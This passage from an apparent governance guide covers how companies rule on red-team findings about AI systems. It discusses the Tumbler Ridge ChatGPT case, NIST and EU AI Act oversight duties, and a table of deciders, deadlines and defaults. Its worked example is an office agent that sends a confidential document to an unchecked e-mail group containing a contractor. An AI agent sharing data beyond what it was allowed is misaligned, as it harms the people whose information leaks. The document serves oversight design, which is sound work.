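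Most red-team findings are far less serious than this. OpenAI has an incident response plan that covers reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and sets out how to rate their severity and whom to notify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A company with an ordinary office agent would need something similar for harms well below 50 deaths, and would have to name the person who makes the final decision on each.

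### A case from live use

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting without telling the police. The case comes from live use, not red teaming, but it shows what can happen when people see a flag and don't escalate it outside the company.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated the flag. Some thought the user's descriptions of gun violence might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided against it because, according to OpenAI, the case did not meet its standard for a referral. The company says it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

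Who made the decision is in dispute. Bond describes lawsuits filed in September 2026 by 30 people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations and policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played a part. He says the investigators and the legal department report to him.

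If the allegation is true, the people with the most relevant knowledge were overruled by people with a different incentive. Even by the newspaper's account, employees who feared real violence could only urge others to act. A written record of who decided, on what evidence and under which rule could have settled the argument about responsibility, though it would not have prevented this.

OpenAI had the suspect's conversations, but some of the missing context was outside the company. Before the shooting, local police had visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. In a case like this, escalation can help even if the reviewers are unsure, because the recipient may have information they lack.

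Whether a referral to the police would have helped here is unknown. British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI in California, claims that one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That may be right, but the police already knew of the suspect and might not have acted differently. The referral would still have taken little effort compared with what was at stake.

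OpenAI has since changed its criteria for calling the police, and O'Leary says that mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promises a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. The company has promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, because the suspect kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

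The Logic reports that Canada's AI minister wanted OpenAI to apply the new rule to messages it had already flagged, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was under way. When a red team's owner changes a rule, the team should likewise reopen the findings it closed under the old one, which red teams often forget to do.

The minister also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures. British Columbia's premier wants a national threshold for reporting, according to Fortune (2026). CIPPIC describes discussions about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, and argues for enforceable duties because OpenAI had not yet explained how it would carry out its promises.

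Outsiders can judge such cases only if they can see the evidence. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and that the company asked a court to review the order. OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but an outside body that has to go to court for evidence can't rule on a finding within days.

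### What NIST and the EU AI Act say about responsibility

Neither the main US guidance nor EU law specifies who must rule on a red-team finding, though both address who is responsible for the risk. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that companies document who is responsible for managing AI risks, define how people will oversee a system, and make executives responsible for decisions about developing and deploying it. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, which supports having someone outside the product team check the owner's decisions.

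The EU AI Act is binding, but its detailed rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Providers must also set out in writing the responsibilities of their managers and staff. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

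For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the EU AI Act requires in most cases that two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so companies need to check the current dates.

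The Act also allows for uncertainty. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to incidents, so a finding from a test would not normally trigger them.

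An office agent that sends e-mail is probably not a high-risk system under the EU law, so the company would have to decide for itself who rules on the group e-mail and by when.

### Deciders, deadlines and defaults

A rule that names who makes the final decision must also cover what happens when that person doesn't respond. If findings close without a response, an owner who wants to release the system can dismiss them by ignoring the message. But if every unanswered finding blocks the system, one person's holiday can stop a launch over something as minor as a rude reply. The default should therefore be whichever outcome would do less harm, if wrong, while the decision is pending.

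Suppose a company already uses the office agent, which e-mails a confidential document to an unchecked group once a day. If each group has a 10% chance of including an outsider and a leak costs $50,000, letting the agent send these e-mails without confirmation costs $5,000 a day on average. Having staff confirm each one takes a minute or two, so that is the better default.

The table below combines the evidence on judges, reviewers and costs. No company or regulator has tested it as a whole, and its deadlines are suggestions. A minor harm is embarrassing or easy to reverse, a serious one affects private data, money or someone's safety, and a catastrophic one could kill many people or disable essential services. Evidence is weak if there is only a judge's flag, partial if checks support the flag but a fact or rule is missing, and strong if a planted marker, an inspection or a specialist has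 confirmed the harm.

| Severity | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Weak | Judge, under a rule the owner has approved | At once | Close as "not reviewed" and include in random checks |
| Minor | Partial | Red team | 10 working days | Close in the same way |
| Minor | Strong | Owner | Before the next release | List as a known fault |
| Serious | Weak | Red team | 3 working days | Pass to the safety team |
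| Serious | Partial | Red team on facts, owner on rules | 1 working day for facts, 2 more for rules | Restrict the feature |
| Serious | Strong | Owner, with the safety team's agreement | 2 working days | Keep the restriction and delay the release |
| Catastrophic | Weak | Safety team, with a specialist | 1 working day | Delay the release |
| Catastrophic | Partial | Safety team, which only the head of the company can overrule, in writing | Same day | Switch off the capability |
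| Catastrophic | Strong | Head of the company, with the safety team's agreement and any outside body the law requires | Same day | Keep it switched off |

The group e-mail starts as a serious finding with partial evidence. On Monday morning the judge flags the test, and the mail system's log confirms that the agent sent the document, but nobody knows who belongs to the group. The red team has until Tuesday morning to get the membership list as it stood when the agent sent the message. If the mail administrator doesn't reply, the agent will need a person's confirmation before it can send documents to groups.

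The list arrives and includes a contractor. The red team can now rule that a contractor received the document, but only the owner can say whether contractors may have it. The owner has until Thursday morning to answer. Suppose the owner hopes to release the agent on Friday and replies that contractors count as staff. If the contract or an existing policy supports this, the red team closes the finding as "no harm" and records the rule for the next case.

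If neither supports it, the safety team can refuse to accept a rule that the owner made up for this case. The finding then has strong evidence, and the owner needs the safety team's agreement to release the agent. They might agree to release it with the confirmation step in place, or to accept the risk in writing until a fixed date, so that the exception doesn't last longer than the reason for it. If they can't agree by Friday, the release waits until the manager above both of them makes and signs the decision.
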